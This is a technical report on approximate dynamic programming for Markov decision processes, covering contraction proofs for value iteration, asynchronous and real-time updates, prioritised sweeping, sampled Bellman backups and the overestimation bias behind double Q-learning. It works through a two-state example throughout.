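# Approximate dynamic programming for Markov decision processes: sampled backups, function approximation and convergence

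## What do exact value iteration and policy evaluation compute, and why do they converge?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent observes the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The new state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and now underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions to take.

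Dynamic programming is the classical way to solve an MDP. It assigns each state a value, which estimates the reward still to come, and repeatedly corrects that value using the values of the states that can follow. When this computation is too large to do in full, approximate dynamic programming updates only some of the states, replaces averages with random samples, or stores the values in a fitted function such as a neural network. Each shortcut removes something that the convergence proof for the exact method relies on, so this report covers the exact method and its proof first.

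### States, policies and values

An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), rewards r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, which keeps the sum of rewards finite over infinitely many steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, because it is proportional to the number of steps in which a reward loses half its weight. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10, and a reward seven steps away has less than half the weight of an immediate one.

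A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action π(s) to each state, and a randomised one assigns probabilities. Two functions measure how good a policy is:

- the value function V^π(s), the expected discounted sum of rewards when the process starts in s and follows π;
- the action-value function Q^π(s, a), the same expectation when the first action is a and π chooses every action after that.

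V* and Q* are the largest values that any policy can achieve. A single policy achieves them in all states at once, and the proof below shows why.

A two-state example illustrates most of what follows. State 1 has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 1 and stays in state 1. "Risk" gives a reward of 0 and moves to state 2 with probability 1/2, otherwise staying in state 1. State 2 gives a reward of 2 on every step forever. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

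State 2 has value 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 under any policy. Always playing safe gives state 1 a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Playing risk until it succeeds gives state 1 a value x that satisfies x = 0.9 × (x/2 + 20/2), so x = 9/0.55 = 16.36. The optimal values are therefore V* = (16.36, 20). Playing safe once and then playing optimally gives Q*(1, safe) = 1 + 0.9 × 16.36 = 15.73, compared with Q*(1, risk) = 16.36. These two values differ by only 0.64, but always playing safe lowers the value of state 1 by 6.36.

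### The two Bellman operators

The equation for x above has a general form. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Reading the right-hand side as an instruction gives an operator, that is, a map from one table of values to another. For a fixed policy π (here a deterministic one) it is

(T^π V)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′),

with the sum over all successors s′. The second operator takes the best action in place of the policy's:

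(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ].

These are called the Bellman operators. Computing the right-hand side for one state is called a backup, and backing up every state once is called a sweep. Both operators also have versions for action values. In the control version, the backup of Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus γ times the average over s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′) over a′.

Policy evaluation finds V^π, the table that T^π leaves unchanged. Value iteration starts from any table V₀ and applies T repeatedly, so V₁ = TV₀, V₂ = TV₁ and so on. When it stops, it returns the greedy policy, which picks the action that attains the maximum in each state's backup.

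### Why repeated backups converge

Take any two tables V and W, and write ‖V − W‖ for the largest gap between them at any state (the maximum norm). Apply T^π to both. The rewards cancel, and what remains at state s is γ times a weighted average of the gaps V(s′) − W(s′). An average is never larger than its largest term, so

‖T^π V − T^π W‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

T also takes a maximum over actions. At a given state, let f(a) and g(a) be the backed-up values of action a under V and W, and let a* be the action that maximizes f. Then max f − max g ≤ f(a*) − g(a*), and the same argument with f and g swapped bounds max g − max f. So the two maxima differ by at most the largest gap for a single action, which the averaging argument already bounds by γ‖V − W‖. Hence ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

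A contraction is a map that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor γ < 1. It cannot have two fixed points, because the distance d between them would satisfy d ≤ γd, which is impossible for d > 0. Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that a fixed point exists, because applying the map repeatedly takes steps that shrink geometrically, so the iterates converge to one.

The fixed point of T^π is V^π, by the definition of a value. Let W be the fixed point of T, and let π be a deterministic policy that is greedy for W. Then T^π W = TW = W, so W is the value of π. For any other policy σ, T^σ W ≤ TW = W, because T takes the maximum over actions. Raising the input to T^σ never lowers its output, so applying T^σ repeatedly to W gives results that stay at or below W and converge to V^σ. Hence V^σ ≤ W in every state, so W = V* and π is optimal in every state.

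Geometric convergence follows in one line. Each sweep shrinks the distance to V* by at least the factor γ, so

‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γ^k ‖V₀ − V*‖.

Chen and colleagues note that value iteration needs at most 1/(1−γ) × log(‖V₀ − V*‖/ε) sweeps to bring the error below ε. This bound does not depend on the number of states, which affects only the amount of computation per sweep.

### Value iteration on the example

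The backups below start from V₀ = (0, 0). The new value of state 1 is the larger of the values in the two action columns.

| Backup | Safe in state 1 | Risk in state 1 | State 2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 18.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35 | 3.80 | 16.20 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.57 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 3.66 | 6.88 | 13.12 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 4.74 | 8.19 | 11.81 |
| 10 | 8.76 | 9.39 | 13.03 | 6.97 |
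| 73 | 15.72 | 16.35 | 19.99 | 0.009 |

At the fourth backup, the greedy action in state 1 changes from safe to risk, and it never changes back. Because value iteration starts from zero, V_k is the best reward obtainable in k steps, and three steps or fewer are too few for risk to yield more reward than safe.

The values take far longer to converge. The error in state 2 after k sweeps is exactly 20 × 0.9^k, which first drops below 0.01 at k = 73 (the general formula gives 76). The factor γ in the convergence bound therefore can't be made smaller in general. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) credits Ronald Howard's 1960 work with showing that the worst case attains this factor. State 2 is about the smallest example of that worst case.

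The greedy policy is right after four backups, but accurate values take 73. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) explains the difference. Adding the same constant to every action value doesn't change the ranking of actions, so an error shared equally by all states doesn't affect the greedy policy. Lee surrounds the line of functions "Q* plus a constant" with a tube whose half-width can be anything below half the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a non-optimal action. Inside the tube the greedy policy is optimal, and further backups stay inside it. In the example the half-width is just under 0.32, and the iterates enter the tube at the fifth backup, one backup after the greedy policy becomes optimal. The contraction bound alone guarantees an optimal policy only after 40 backups, because it has to bring every action value within 0.32 of its true value.

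The part of the error that differs between states can also shrink at a faster rate than γ. Once risk is the greedy action, the difference between the two states' errors is multiplied by 0.45 in each sweep. After ten sweeps both values are still about 7 too low, but the difference between them is right to within 0.004. Mustafin and colleagues prove a rate strictly better than γ for such differences, provided that the optimal policy is unique and eventually leads from every state to the same recurrent group of states. The example meets these conditions, since risk always ends in state 2. Lee's rate has to hold for arbitrary sequences of policies, and it is no better than 0.9 in this example because the two states never mix under the safe policy. The ranking may therefore settle faster than γ implies, but how much faster depends on the process, and a user who does not know the process can rely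 only on the rate γ.

### Solving for the values directly

For a fixed policy π there is no maximum, so V = T^π V is a system of linear equations, one per state: (I − γP_π)V = r_π, where P_π and r_π contain the transition probabilities and rewards under π. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that this system always has exactly one solution. Multiplying a nonzero vector by γP_π shrinks its largest entry in absolute value, so I − γP_π cannot send that vector to zero. Policy evaluation can therefore solve the system by elimination, or by applying T^π repeatedly when the system is large.

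Policy iteration evaluates a policy exactly, switches to the greedy policy for the resulting values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In the example, evaluating "always safe" gives (10, 20). Under these values, risk is worth 0.45 × (10 + 20) = 13.5, compared with 10 for safe, so the policy switches. Evaluating the new policy shows that it is optimal.

Policy iteration usually needs few rounds in practice. For any fixed discount factor, the number of operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. But *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives deterministic MDPs on which Howard's version, which switches every improvable state at once, needs exponentially many rounds. Both results can hold only if the discount factor in those MDPs approaches 1 as the MDPs grow.

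### What a sweep costs

A sweep visits |S| states, tries |A| actions in each and sums over up to |S| successors, so it takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations. If the MDP is given as plain tables of probabilities, no algorithm can solve it in fewer than this order of operations. The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* give the argument, which goes back to Chen and Wang (2017). Suppose a third of the states are "heaven", with reward 1 forever, and a third are "hell", with reward 0 forever. In each remaining state, one action leads to some heaven state and all the others lead to hell. The row of probabilities for each action then holds a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and an algorithm must read a constant fraction of the row to find the 1. There are on the order of |S||A| such rows, so it must read on the order of |S|²|A| entries in total.

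The bound depends on the input format, though. If each row lists cumulative probabilities instead, a binary search finds the jump in about log|S| look-ups.

The exact method breaks down on large problems for three reasons. First, each sweep must visit every state. A system described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and the transition table for one action has about 10^18 entries. Second, each backup computes an expectation, but the probabilities may be unknown, or known only through a slow simulator. Third, the values may not fit in memory. With 60 yes-or-no variables, storing one value per state takes about 10^18 entries. These difficulties don't always occur together. A small inventory problem with unknown demand has only the second, while a board game with exact rules may have the first and third.

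### Backups that are slightly wrong

Every remedy for these obstacles replaces TV by something near it. Suppose that each sweep produces TV_k plus an error of at most ε in every state. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, trace how the errors build up. The contraction shrinks the old error by γ and the new sweep adds ε, so

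‖V_{k+1} − V*‖ ≤ γ ‖V_k − V*‖ + ε.

Unrolling this gives the bound γ^k ‖V₀ − V*‖ + ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) on the error after k iterations, so in the limit the values lie within ε/(1−γ) of V*. They may keep changing within that range and never converge.

The next thing to settle is what the greedy policy loses when the values are off by some η. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked this because they wanted to know whether small approximation errors could ruin performance. Let V be within η of V*, let π be greedy for V, and let L be the largest loss V* − V^π over all states. Replacing V* by V inside a backup changes the result by at most γη, so

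V* − V^π = TV* − T^π V^π ≤ TV − T^π V^π + γη.

Because π is greedy, TV = T^π V. Changing V back to V* costs another γη and leaves T^π V* − T^π V^π, which is at most γL. So L ≤ 2γη + γL, which rearranges to

L ≤ 2γη/(1−γ).

For a policy that is greedy with respect to approximate action values, the factor γ in the numerator disappears and the bound is 2η/(1−γ).

Substituting η = ε/(1−γ) into the bound for V gives the standard guarantee for approximate value iteration, which is that the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the values end within 0.1 of the true values and the policy loses at most 1.8. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), enters the bound twice because errors accumulate in the values and because the policy can repeat a poor choice at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the second effect with γ = 0.99, where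 the policy can lose up to 198 times the error in the values.

The bound is pessimistic in the example. Value errors of up to 0.1 cause no loss, because they shift the comparison between safe and risk by at most 0.09 and the gap is 0.64. Errors of about 0.71, upwards in state 1 and downwards in state 2, make safe look as good as risk. If the policy then plays safe, it loses 6.36, half of the 12.73 that the bound allows.

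The full 1.8 is possible too. Scherrer and Lesner use a corridor of numbered cells. Moving one cell down incurs no penalty, while staying put incurs one that approaches 2γε/(1−γ) in the far cells, or 0.18 with the numbers above. At sweep k the error is −ε in cell k and +ε in cell k+1, so the errors move one cell up the corridor with each sweep. In cell k+1, the accumulated errors make staying look exactly as good as moving. A greedy policy that breaks the tie in favour of staying remains there for ever, and 0.18 per step over an effective horizon of 10 comes to 1.8. Errors that combine in this way are presumably rare, but an analysis that uses only their maximum size cannot exclude them.

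The same authors found that the loss can be reduced by having the agent cycle through the last m greedy policies, newest first, instead of running only the last one. The limiting bound becomes 2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)), which is 0.28 at m = 10 instead of 1.8, and falls towards 0.18 as m grows. This requires storing m policies.

A user cannot measure η directly because V* is unknown. But by the triangle inequality, if one exact sweep changes no value by more than δ, then V is within δ/(1−γ) of V*. Singh and Yee recommend this bound, which they take from Porteus (1971), because δ is easy to compute from two successive tables. The bound is exact in the example, where the change in state 2 is always a tenth of the remaining error. All of these bounds require the error to be small in every state, which is seldom guaranteed for a function fitted to finite data.

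### Four kinds of access

Which approximations are available depends on how the user can access the process. With a known model, the user can read P and r directly and compute exact backups wherever time allows. A generative model is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sampled next state and reward. In the example, a user could query (1, risk) a thousand times and see state 2 about half the time.

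A single trajectory is more restrictive, because the learner chooses only its actions and the process determines the states. If the learner starts in state 1 and keeps playing risk, it gets two tries on average before it moves to state 2, and it never returns to state 1. Further steps can't improve its estimate of that transition's probability, which is 1/2. Proofs for this setting therefore have to assume that the relevant states recur or that the process restarts from time to time. The learner also has to give up some immediate reward to learn about actions it has not tried.

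With a fixed data set, the learner cannot choose which states and actions to sample. It can only reuse records generated by another policy, called the behaviour policy. If that policy always took the safe action in state 1, the data contain nothing about the risky action or state 2, so they are equally consistent with the risky action being worth 16.36 and with it being worth zero.

Each kind of access also provides the ones after it. A known model can generate samples on request, a simulator can generate a trajectory, and a stored trajectory is a data set. Recovering an earlier kind from a later one requires estimation, and the coverage of the data limits the accuracy of the estimates.

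## Does convergence survive if only sampled states are updated?

Value iteration still converges if it backs up one state at a time, as long as it backs up every state infinitely often. This assumes that the values fit in a table and that each backup computes its expectation exactly. The state chosen for each backup, called the seed state, can come from a fixed list, a random draw or a simulated run of the process.

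### Backing up one state at a time

Asynchronous value iteration keeps a single table V. At each step it picks a seed state s, computes (TV)(s), writes the result into the entry for s and leaves every other entry unchanged. The next backup uses the new entry. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) traces the method to work by Dimitri Bertsekas in 1982.

The convergence proof needs only the contraction property. Let E be the largest error in the starting table. Since V* = TV*, a backup at any seed state s satisfies

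|(TV)(s) − V*(s)| ≤ γ ‖V − V*‖ ≤ γE.

The entry just written is therefore within γE of its true value, and the others are still within E. Every later backup also starts from a table whose errors are at most E, so its new entry is within γE too. A round ends once every state has been backed up at least once, and all the errors are then at most γE. The same argument applies to the next round with γE in place of E, so after n rounds the largest error is at most γ^n E. If the algorithm selects every state infinitely often, it completes infinitely many rounds and the error goes to zero, regardless of the order of the states or the length of the gaps between visits. The same proof with T^π in place of T covers policy evaluation.

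In the two-state example, dropping the condition can produce a suboptimal policy. If the values start at (0, 0) and state 2 is never backed up, its value stays at 0 while the value of state 1 rises to 10. The estimated value of the risky action is then 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, so the greedy policy always plays safe and loses 6.36 relative to the optimal policy, however many times state 1 is backed up.

The proof also depends on measuring error by the maximum norm. The tables within E of V* in that norm form a box, with one interval per state, so a table in the box stays there when one entry changes within its interval. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis built their general asynchronous convergence theorem on this fact. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) restates the theorem, which requires a shrinking sequence of nested sets, each a product of one set per component.

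A contraction in Euclidean distance does not guarantee convergence when coordinates are updated separately. One example is the map that rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees about the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.9. If both coordinates are updated together, the point converges to the origin. If the first coordinate is updated alone until it settles, then the second, and the cycle repeats, each cycle multiplies the second coordinate by about −3. The point then diverges, even though both coordinates are updated infinitely often.

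Boxes also make the method robust to stale information. If several processors share the work, one may use values that another has since replaced, but these still lie in an earlier box. The method converges as long as old values eventually drop out of use. *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure* (2026) tested this with four workers on random MDPs of 200 to 1,000 states, adding Anderson acceleration, which extrapolates from several recent tables. The acceleration made asynchronous runs about 1.3 times as fast at discount factors up to 0.95. At 0.99 it still helped but needed a larger iteration budget.

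Policy iteration converges less reliably when only sampled states are updated. Its "optimistic" version applies T^π a few times to the current table before switching policy, instead of evaluating π exactly. Bertsekas (2011) notes in *Approximate policy iteration* that this converges from any initial table when all states are updated together. Updating one state at a time requires an initial table that satisfies T^π V ≥ V when maximizing rewards. T^π moves the values towards V^π, which may lie far below V*, so backups under an outdated policy can take the table outside the box around V*.

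A backup can also maximize over only a subset of actions, as in the algorithm from *Doubly-Asynchronous Value Iteration* (2022), which stores a policy alongside the value table. This algorithm converges from any initial table if it samples all states infinitely often.

### How the order changes the speed

A full sweep is a round of exactly |S| backups. Uniform random sampling takes longer to finish a round because it keeps drawing states it has already updated. With 1,000 states, 1,000 draws miss about 368 of them, and updating every state takes about 7,500 draws on average. In general, the average is |S| × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/|S|), or roughly |S| ln |S|. The guaranteed rate per backup is therefore about 7.5 times slower than for sweeps. Actual progress is usually faster, since many states receive several useful backups before the last few receive their first. Shuffling the states before each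 sweep keeps the order random and avoids the extra factor.

The order of backups can matter far more than this. Suppose all values start at zero in a corridor of 1,000 states, where each state leads to the next and only the last step, out of the corridor, gives a reward. A sweep from the last state to the first gets every value right in one pass, because each backup uses a successor value that is already correct. A sweep from first to last corrects only one more value.

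| Choice of seed states | Backups until all 1,000 values are exact |
|---|---|
| Sweep in reverse order | 1,000 |
| Sweeps in forward order | 1,000,000 |
| Trajectories from the first state | 1,000,000 |
| Uniform sampling | 1,000,000 on average |

Uniform sampling does as badly as forward sweeps here because it must draw the last state, then the one before it, and so on, and each takes 1,000 draws on average. Trajectories visit the states in forward order, so they have the same problem. A learner that stores its transitions and replays them (experience replay) can choose a better order.

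When an MDP contains loops, as most do, no backup order finishes in one pass, but a good order still reduces the number of backups. In the two-state example, state 2 depends only on itself. Backing it up 73 times and then backing up state 1 11 times brings both errors below 0.01 in 84 backups. Full sweeps take 146, because each of the 73 sweeps backs up both states.

Randomness can also help an exact solver that does not sample states. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts policy iteration from a policy drawn uniformly at random and alternates random steps with blocks of ordinary policy iteration. This gives a better running-time bound than the deterministic variant, but each ordinary step still updates the policy in every state. In contrast, *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions* (2026) randomises the seed state, a method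 it calls chaotic iteration, in two-player games whose transition probabilities the algorithm is still estimating.

### Real-time dynamic programming

In a large problem, a user may care only about the states that a good policy can reach from a given start. *Learning to Act Using Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) introduced real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which concentrates its backups on those states. RTDP repeatedly simulates runs from a start state. At each state it visits, it performs an exact backup, takes the greedy action and moves to a random successor.

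Greedy runs can easily violate the condition that every state keeps receiving backups. In the two-state example with initial values of (0, 0), safe looks better in state 1, so the run stays there and never reaches state 2. This is the failure described above. With initial values of (20, 20), the largest that rewards of at most 2 could produce, the first three backups of state 1 choose safe and lower its value to 19, 18.1 and 17.29. At the fourth, safe is worth 16.56 and risk 16.78, so the run takes risk. If each run later restarts in state 1, the value of state 1 settles at 16.36 and the policy is optimal.

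If the initial estimates are optimistic, with V ≥ V* in every state, RTDP can leave some states out of its updates and still find optimal actions in the states it keeps visiting. Raising the input to T never lowers its output, so V ≥ V* implies TV ≥ TV* = V*, and the estimates stay optimistic after every backup. Suppose the runs eventually stay within some set R of states. Every state in R keeps receiving backups, so the values there settle. The greedy actions in R don't lead out of it, because repeatedly taking an action that could do so would eventually take a run outside R. The settled values in R are therefore the greedy policy's true values, which cannot exceed V*. They cannot be below V* either, because the estimates remain optimistic, so they equal V*. Estimates outside R may still be much too high, but the greedy policy stays in R despite them, and lowering them to their correct values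 would not change its actions there.

Barto and colleagues proved their result for undiscounted problems that end at a goal, under four conditions:

- goal states start with value zero;
- some policy reaches a goal with probability one from every start state;
- every step from a non-goal state has a strictly negative reward;
- no initial value is below the optimal one.

Setting all values to zero satisfies the last condition, because every optimal value is zero or less. RTDP then converges, with probability one, to a policy that is optimal in every relevant state, meaning every state that some optimal policy can reach from a start state.

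In their racetrack experiment, RTDP needed about half as many backups as in-place value iteration. A car has to round a bend and cross the finish line in as few steps as possible, and hitting the edge of the track sends it back to a random start state. The car can reach 9,115 states, but only 599 are relevant. Averaged over 25 runs, in-place value iteration took 28 sweeps, or 252,784 backups, before no value changed by more than 0.0001 in a sweep. RTDP took about 4,000 episodes and 127,600 backups before the average time to finish stopped improving. Both found policies that finish in 14 to 15 steps. RTDP backed up about four-fifths of the states ten times or fewer, and about 290 of them not at all.

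Much of this halving may come from the different stopping rules. Value iteration already had a nearly optimal policy after 15 sweeps, or 136,725 backups, and RTDP used only about 7% fewer backups than that. RTDP's policy may also have been good before it met its own stopping test, so the true saving is hard to determine. However, identifying value iteration's good policy early requires running test episodes after every sweep.

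Sampling states along trajectories helps most when good policies visit only a small part of a large state space. On randomly generated tasks with 1,000 states, backups along the current policy's trajectories improve the policy's value at the start state faster at first than uniform backups do, but more slowly later, because they keep returning to states whose values are already correct. With 10,000 states and one successor per action, the early advantage is large and lasts much longer.

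RTDP also gives no signal that it has finished. *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP* notes that it converges only asymptotically, which makes it awkward as an off-line solver. One remedy is to keep a second table that bounds V* from the other side, so that the gap between the two tables limits the possible loss. McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon use this method in *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming* to obtain performance guarantees while visiting only a fraction of the states. Smith and Simmons's Focused RTDP also keeps two bounds, and directs its runs towards the successors that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. It needed up to six times fewer backups than HDP, a leading algorithm of the time.

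### Prioritised sweeping

In the corridor, almost all the wasted backups recompute a value that cannot have changed. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) avoids them by keeping a queue of states, ordered by how much a backup might change each one. The algorithm takes the top state, backs it up and records the size Δ of the change. If another state leads to the updated one with probability p, this change can alter its value by at most γpΔ. That bound becomes the other state's priority unless it already has a higher one. In the corridor, once the last state is in the queue, the algorithm reproduces the reverse sweep and its 1,000 backups.

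This rule converges if the priorities are the exact residuals |(TV)(s) − V(s)|, even though a state with low priority might wait indefinitely, which seems to conflict with the requirement that every state receives backups for ever. Suppose the algorithm eventually stopped choosing some states. The values of the others would settle and their residuals would shrink to zero, so any abandoned state with a positive residual would eventually have the highest priority and be chosen again. Hence all residuals go to zero and V converges to V*. A user can also stop early. If every residual is at most 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the earlier bound δ/(1−γ) puts every value within 0.01 of its optimal value.

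In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, the conference version of the work, Moore and Atkeson measured the savings for a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities as it explores. They compared it with Dyna, which also learns a model but chooses its extra backups without a priority queue. Optimistic Dyna favours unfamiliar states, as their learner does, so the two differ mainly in how they choose backups. In the mazes, both methods could process ten states per observed transition.

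| Task | Optimistic Dyna | Prioritised sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 117 states | 900 | 1,200 |
| Maze, 605 states | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| Maze, 4,528 states | 245,000 | 59,000 |
| Same maze size, half of moves random | 310,000 | 200,000 |
| Moving a rod past obstacles | 55,000 | 14,000 |

The numbers are counts of observed transitions until 98% of later decisions were optimal in the mazes, and until convergence in the rod task. Prioritised sweeping needed more observations than Dyna in the 117-state maze but about three-quarters fewer in the largest one. Random moves reduced the advantage, presumably because a change in a state's value then affects more predecessors, but each one less. In the rod task, with 100 backups per observation, prioritised sweeping took 330 seconds and Dyna took 1,500. Allowing 2,000 backups cut Dyna's observations to 21,000 but nearly doubled its running time, while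 prioritised sweeping barely changed because it had already extracted nearly all the information in its observations.

The queue needs a list of each state's predecessors, which a simulator that only runs forwards does not supply. It can also be slow to react when rewards change. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Pham and Dam, 2026) shows that if the reward changes in one state, after K backups every state more than K steps upstream still has priority zero. Pham and Dam add a second term to the priority, a discounted sum of the residuals along a walk from the state, and report faster replanning on grid and random MDPs. Backing up a state whose residual is zero leaves its value unchanged, so the new term cannot make a distant backup useful before the change reaches that state. The main queue therefore still admits only states with non-zero residuals,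 and the new term reorders them.

### When states share parameters

All these methods approach the same V*. When values are stored in a table, sampling state 1 nine times as often as state 2 affects how soon each entry becomes accurate but not the value it approaches, because each state has its own entry, which backups of other states don't overwrite.

With a fitted function, the answer depends on how often each state appears in the data. Suppose a single number v represents the value of both states in the example and minimises the average squared distance to the true values, 16.36 and 20. If the two states appear equally often, v is 18.18. If state 1 supplies nine-tenths of the data, v is 16.73. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove this difference, even if both states are visited infinitely often. The same dependence appears when the true values are unknown and the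 function is fitted to its own backups. Bertsekas points out that the solution of the projected Bellman equation, in which a fitted value function equals the best fit to its own backup, depends on how the fit weights the states. One update can also change the values of many states at once, so the proof that confined each backup to its own side of the box no longer applies.

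## How can sampled actions and successors stand in for exact expectations?

An exact backup averages the value of the next state over every possible successor. If the probabilities are unknown, or the successors are too many to list, a generative model can supply random successors instead, and the average over a batch of them replaces the expectation. For each action a in state s, draw M successors s′₁, …, s′_M and compute

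(T̂V)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + (γ/M) Σ V(s′_i) ].

Haskell, Jain and Kalathil (2013), in *Empirical Dynamic Programming*, call T̂ the empirical Bellman operator. Applying it takes M|A| simulator calls per state, regardless of the number of states. The version for policy evaluation uses the policy's action instead of maximizing over actions.

### How large a batch is enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average strays from its expectation. If M independent draws lie in an interval of width B, their average misses the expectation by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2Mt²/B²). Let B be the spread between the largest and smallest entries of V. The discount factor shrinks the error, so t = ε/γ keeps the estimate for one action within ε. Requiring this for all |S||A| state-action pairs at once, with total failure probability δ, gives

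M ≥ (γ²B²/2ε²) × ln(2|S||A|/δ).

If every action's estimate is within ε, so is their maximum, by the argument that made T a contraction.

The two-state example has three state-action pairs. With B = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 78,000 successors per pair. Near the optimal values, the two states' values differ by only 3.64, and using that spread for B cuts the number to about 2,600. Halving ε quadruples M, the number of successors per pair, while increasing the number of pairs from three to ten million only raises M about fourfold. *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* (Szepesvári and Munos, 2005) gives a bound of the same form for a method that backs up only N seed states. N replaces |S| inside the logarithm, so the bound also holds for infinite state spaces.

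Hoeffding's inequality requires the table V to be fixed before the draws. Fresh draws in every round satisfy this, and the earlier bound for slightly wrong backups then guarantees that the values are within ε/(1−γ) of V* in the limit, as long as no round fails. Reusing one batch in every round takes fewer samples but breaks the assumption, because the table after the first round depends on the batch. To handle this, Szepesvári and Munos require the averages to be accurate for every function the method might produce, which adds a measure of the size of the function class to the logarithm.

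A table allows a shorter argument. A reused batch defines an estimated MDP, whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies. Value iteration on this MDP is exact, so it converges to a fixed point V̂. Since V* does not depend on the batch, Hoeffding's inequality gives ‖T̂V* − V*‖ ≤ ε. One sweep of the estimated MDP therefore changes V* by at most ε, so by the earlier one-sweep bound, V̂ is within ε/(1−γ) of V*. In the example, if 520 of a thousand trials of the risk action reach state 2, the estimated MDP gives state 1 a value of 16.48 instead of 16.36. Chen and colleagues report that planning in an estimated model like this attains the statistically optimal number of samples.

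### Why control is harder than evaluation

Sampled policy evaluation is correct on average even with M = 1, where each update draws one action from the policy and one successor, then uses r + γV(s′) as the new value. The expected new value is exactly (T^π V)(s), because T^π takes a weighted average of r + γV(s′) over actions and successors. If every round uses fresh draws, they are independent of the current table, so the expected table after k rounds is the one that k exact sweeps would produce.

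Individual tables remain noisy. Suppose the policy in the example always takes the risk and state 2 already has its correct value of 20. With one successor per round, the value of state 1 becomes 18 when the draw is state 2, and 0.9 times its old value otherwise. Its long-run average is the correct 16.36, but its standard deviation is 2.1 and does not shrink with more rounds. With 100 successors per round, the standard deviation falls to 0.18.

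Control also takes a maximum over actions, and the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average because an estimate is more likely to be the largest when its error is positive. In the example, applying T̂ to V* = (16.36, 20) with one successor per action always gives 15.73 for Safe. For Risk it gives 18 or 14.73 with equal probability, which averages to the correct 16.36. But when Risk's estimate is 14.73, the maximum is Safe's 15.73, so the backup averages (18 + 15.73)/2 = 16.86, which is 0.5 too high.

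Averaging more backups of this kind does not help, because they all have the same bias. The averaged backup has its own fixed point, which satisfies x = (18 + 1 + 0.9x)/2, so x = 17.27. This is the value for a player who can see where risk would lead before choosing, and who plays safe whenever risk would fail. A larger batch removes this advantage fairly quickly:

| Successors per action | Bias of the backup at V* | Fixed point for state 1 |
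|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 17.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16.82 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 16.59 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 16.41 |

At 17.27, an exact backup still gives risk the higher value, though the gap between the actions has shrunk from 0.64 to 0.23. With a small change to the problem, the bias produces the wrong policy. If the reward for safe were 1.2 instead of 1, risk would still be optimal, but the fixed point for M = 1 would be 17.45, and the greedy policy for that value would always choose safe. That policy has a value of 12, compared with 16.36 for the optimal policy.

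### Action values and double Q-learning

The backup for action values takes the largest Q(s′, a′) at each successor s′ and then averages over successors. Because the expectation is outside the maximum, one sampled successor gives an unbiased estimate of the backup for a fixed table Q. At Q*, the sampled backup of (1, risk) is either 18 or 14.73, and its average is 16.36. The learner can average any number of these samples before comparing risk with safe, whereas a learner that stores state values has to take the maximum in each backup before averaging.

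This advantage depends on averaging the sampled backups. If the learner instead overwrites each action value with its newest one-sample backup in every round, the larger of the two action values in state 1 follows exactly the same random path as the state value did, and its long-run average is again 17.27. The bias now arises because the entries Q(s′, a′) inside the maximum are themselves noisy, and taking the maximum tends to select those that are too high; it no longer comes from sampling the successor. Averaging over many rounds reduces the noise and therefore the bias, but some of both remains at any finite time.

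The bias can be large when there are many actions. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values from sampled transitions, on a model of roulette with 170 possible bets and an option to stop playing, which yields $0. Nearly every one-dollar bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so stopping is optimal. When each estimate was the average of all its past targets, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 updates of every action. Giving recent targets more weight lowered these values only to about $9.60. All bets lead back to the same state, so each overestimated maximum enters the next target for every bet, and the errors accumulate over the effective horizon of 20 steps.

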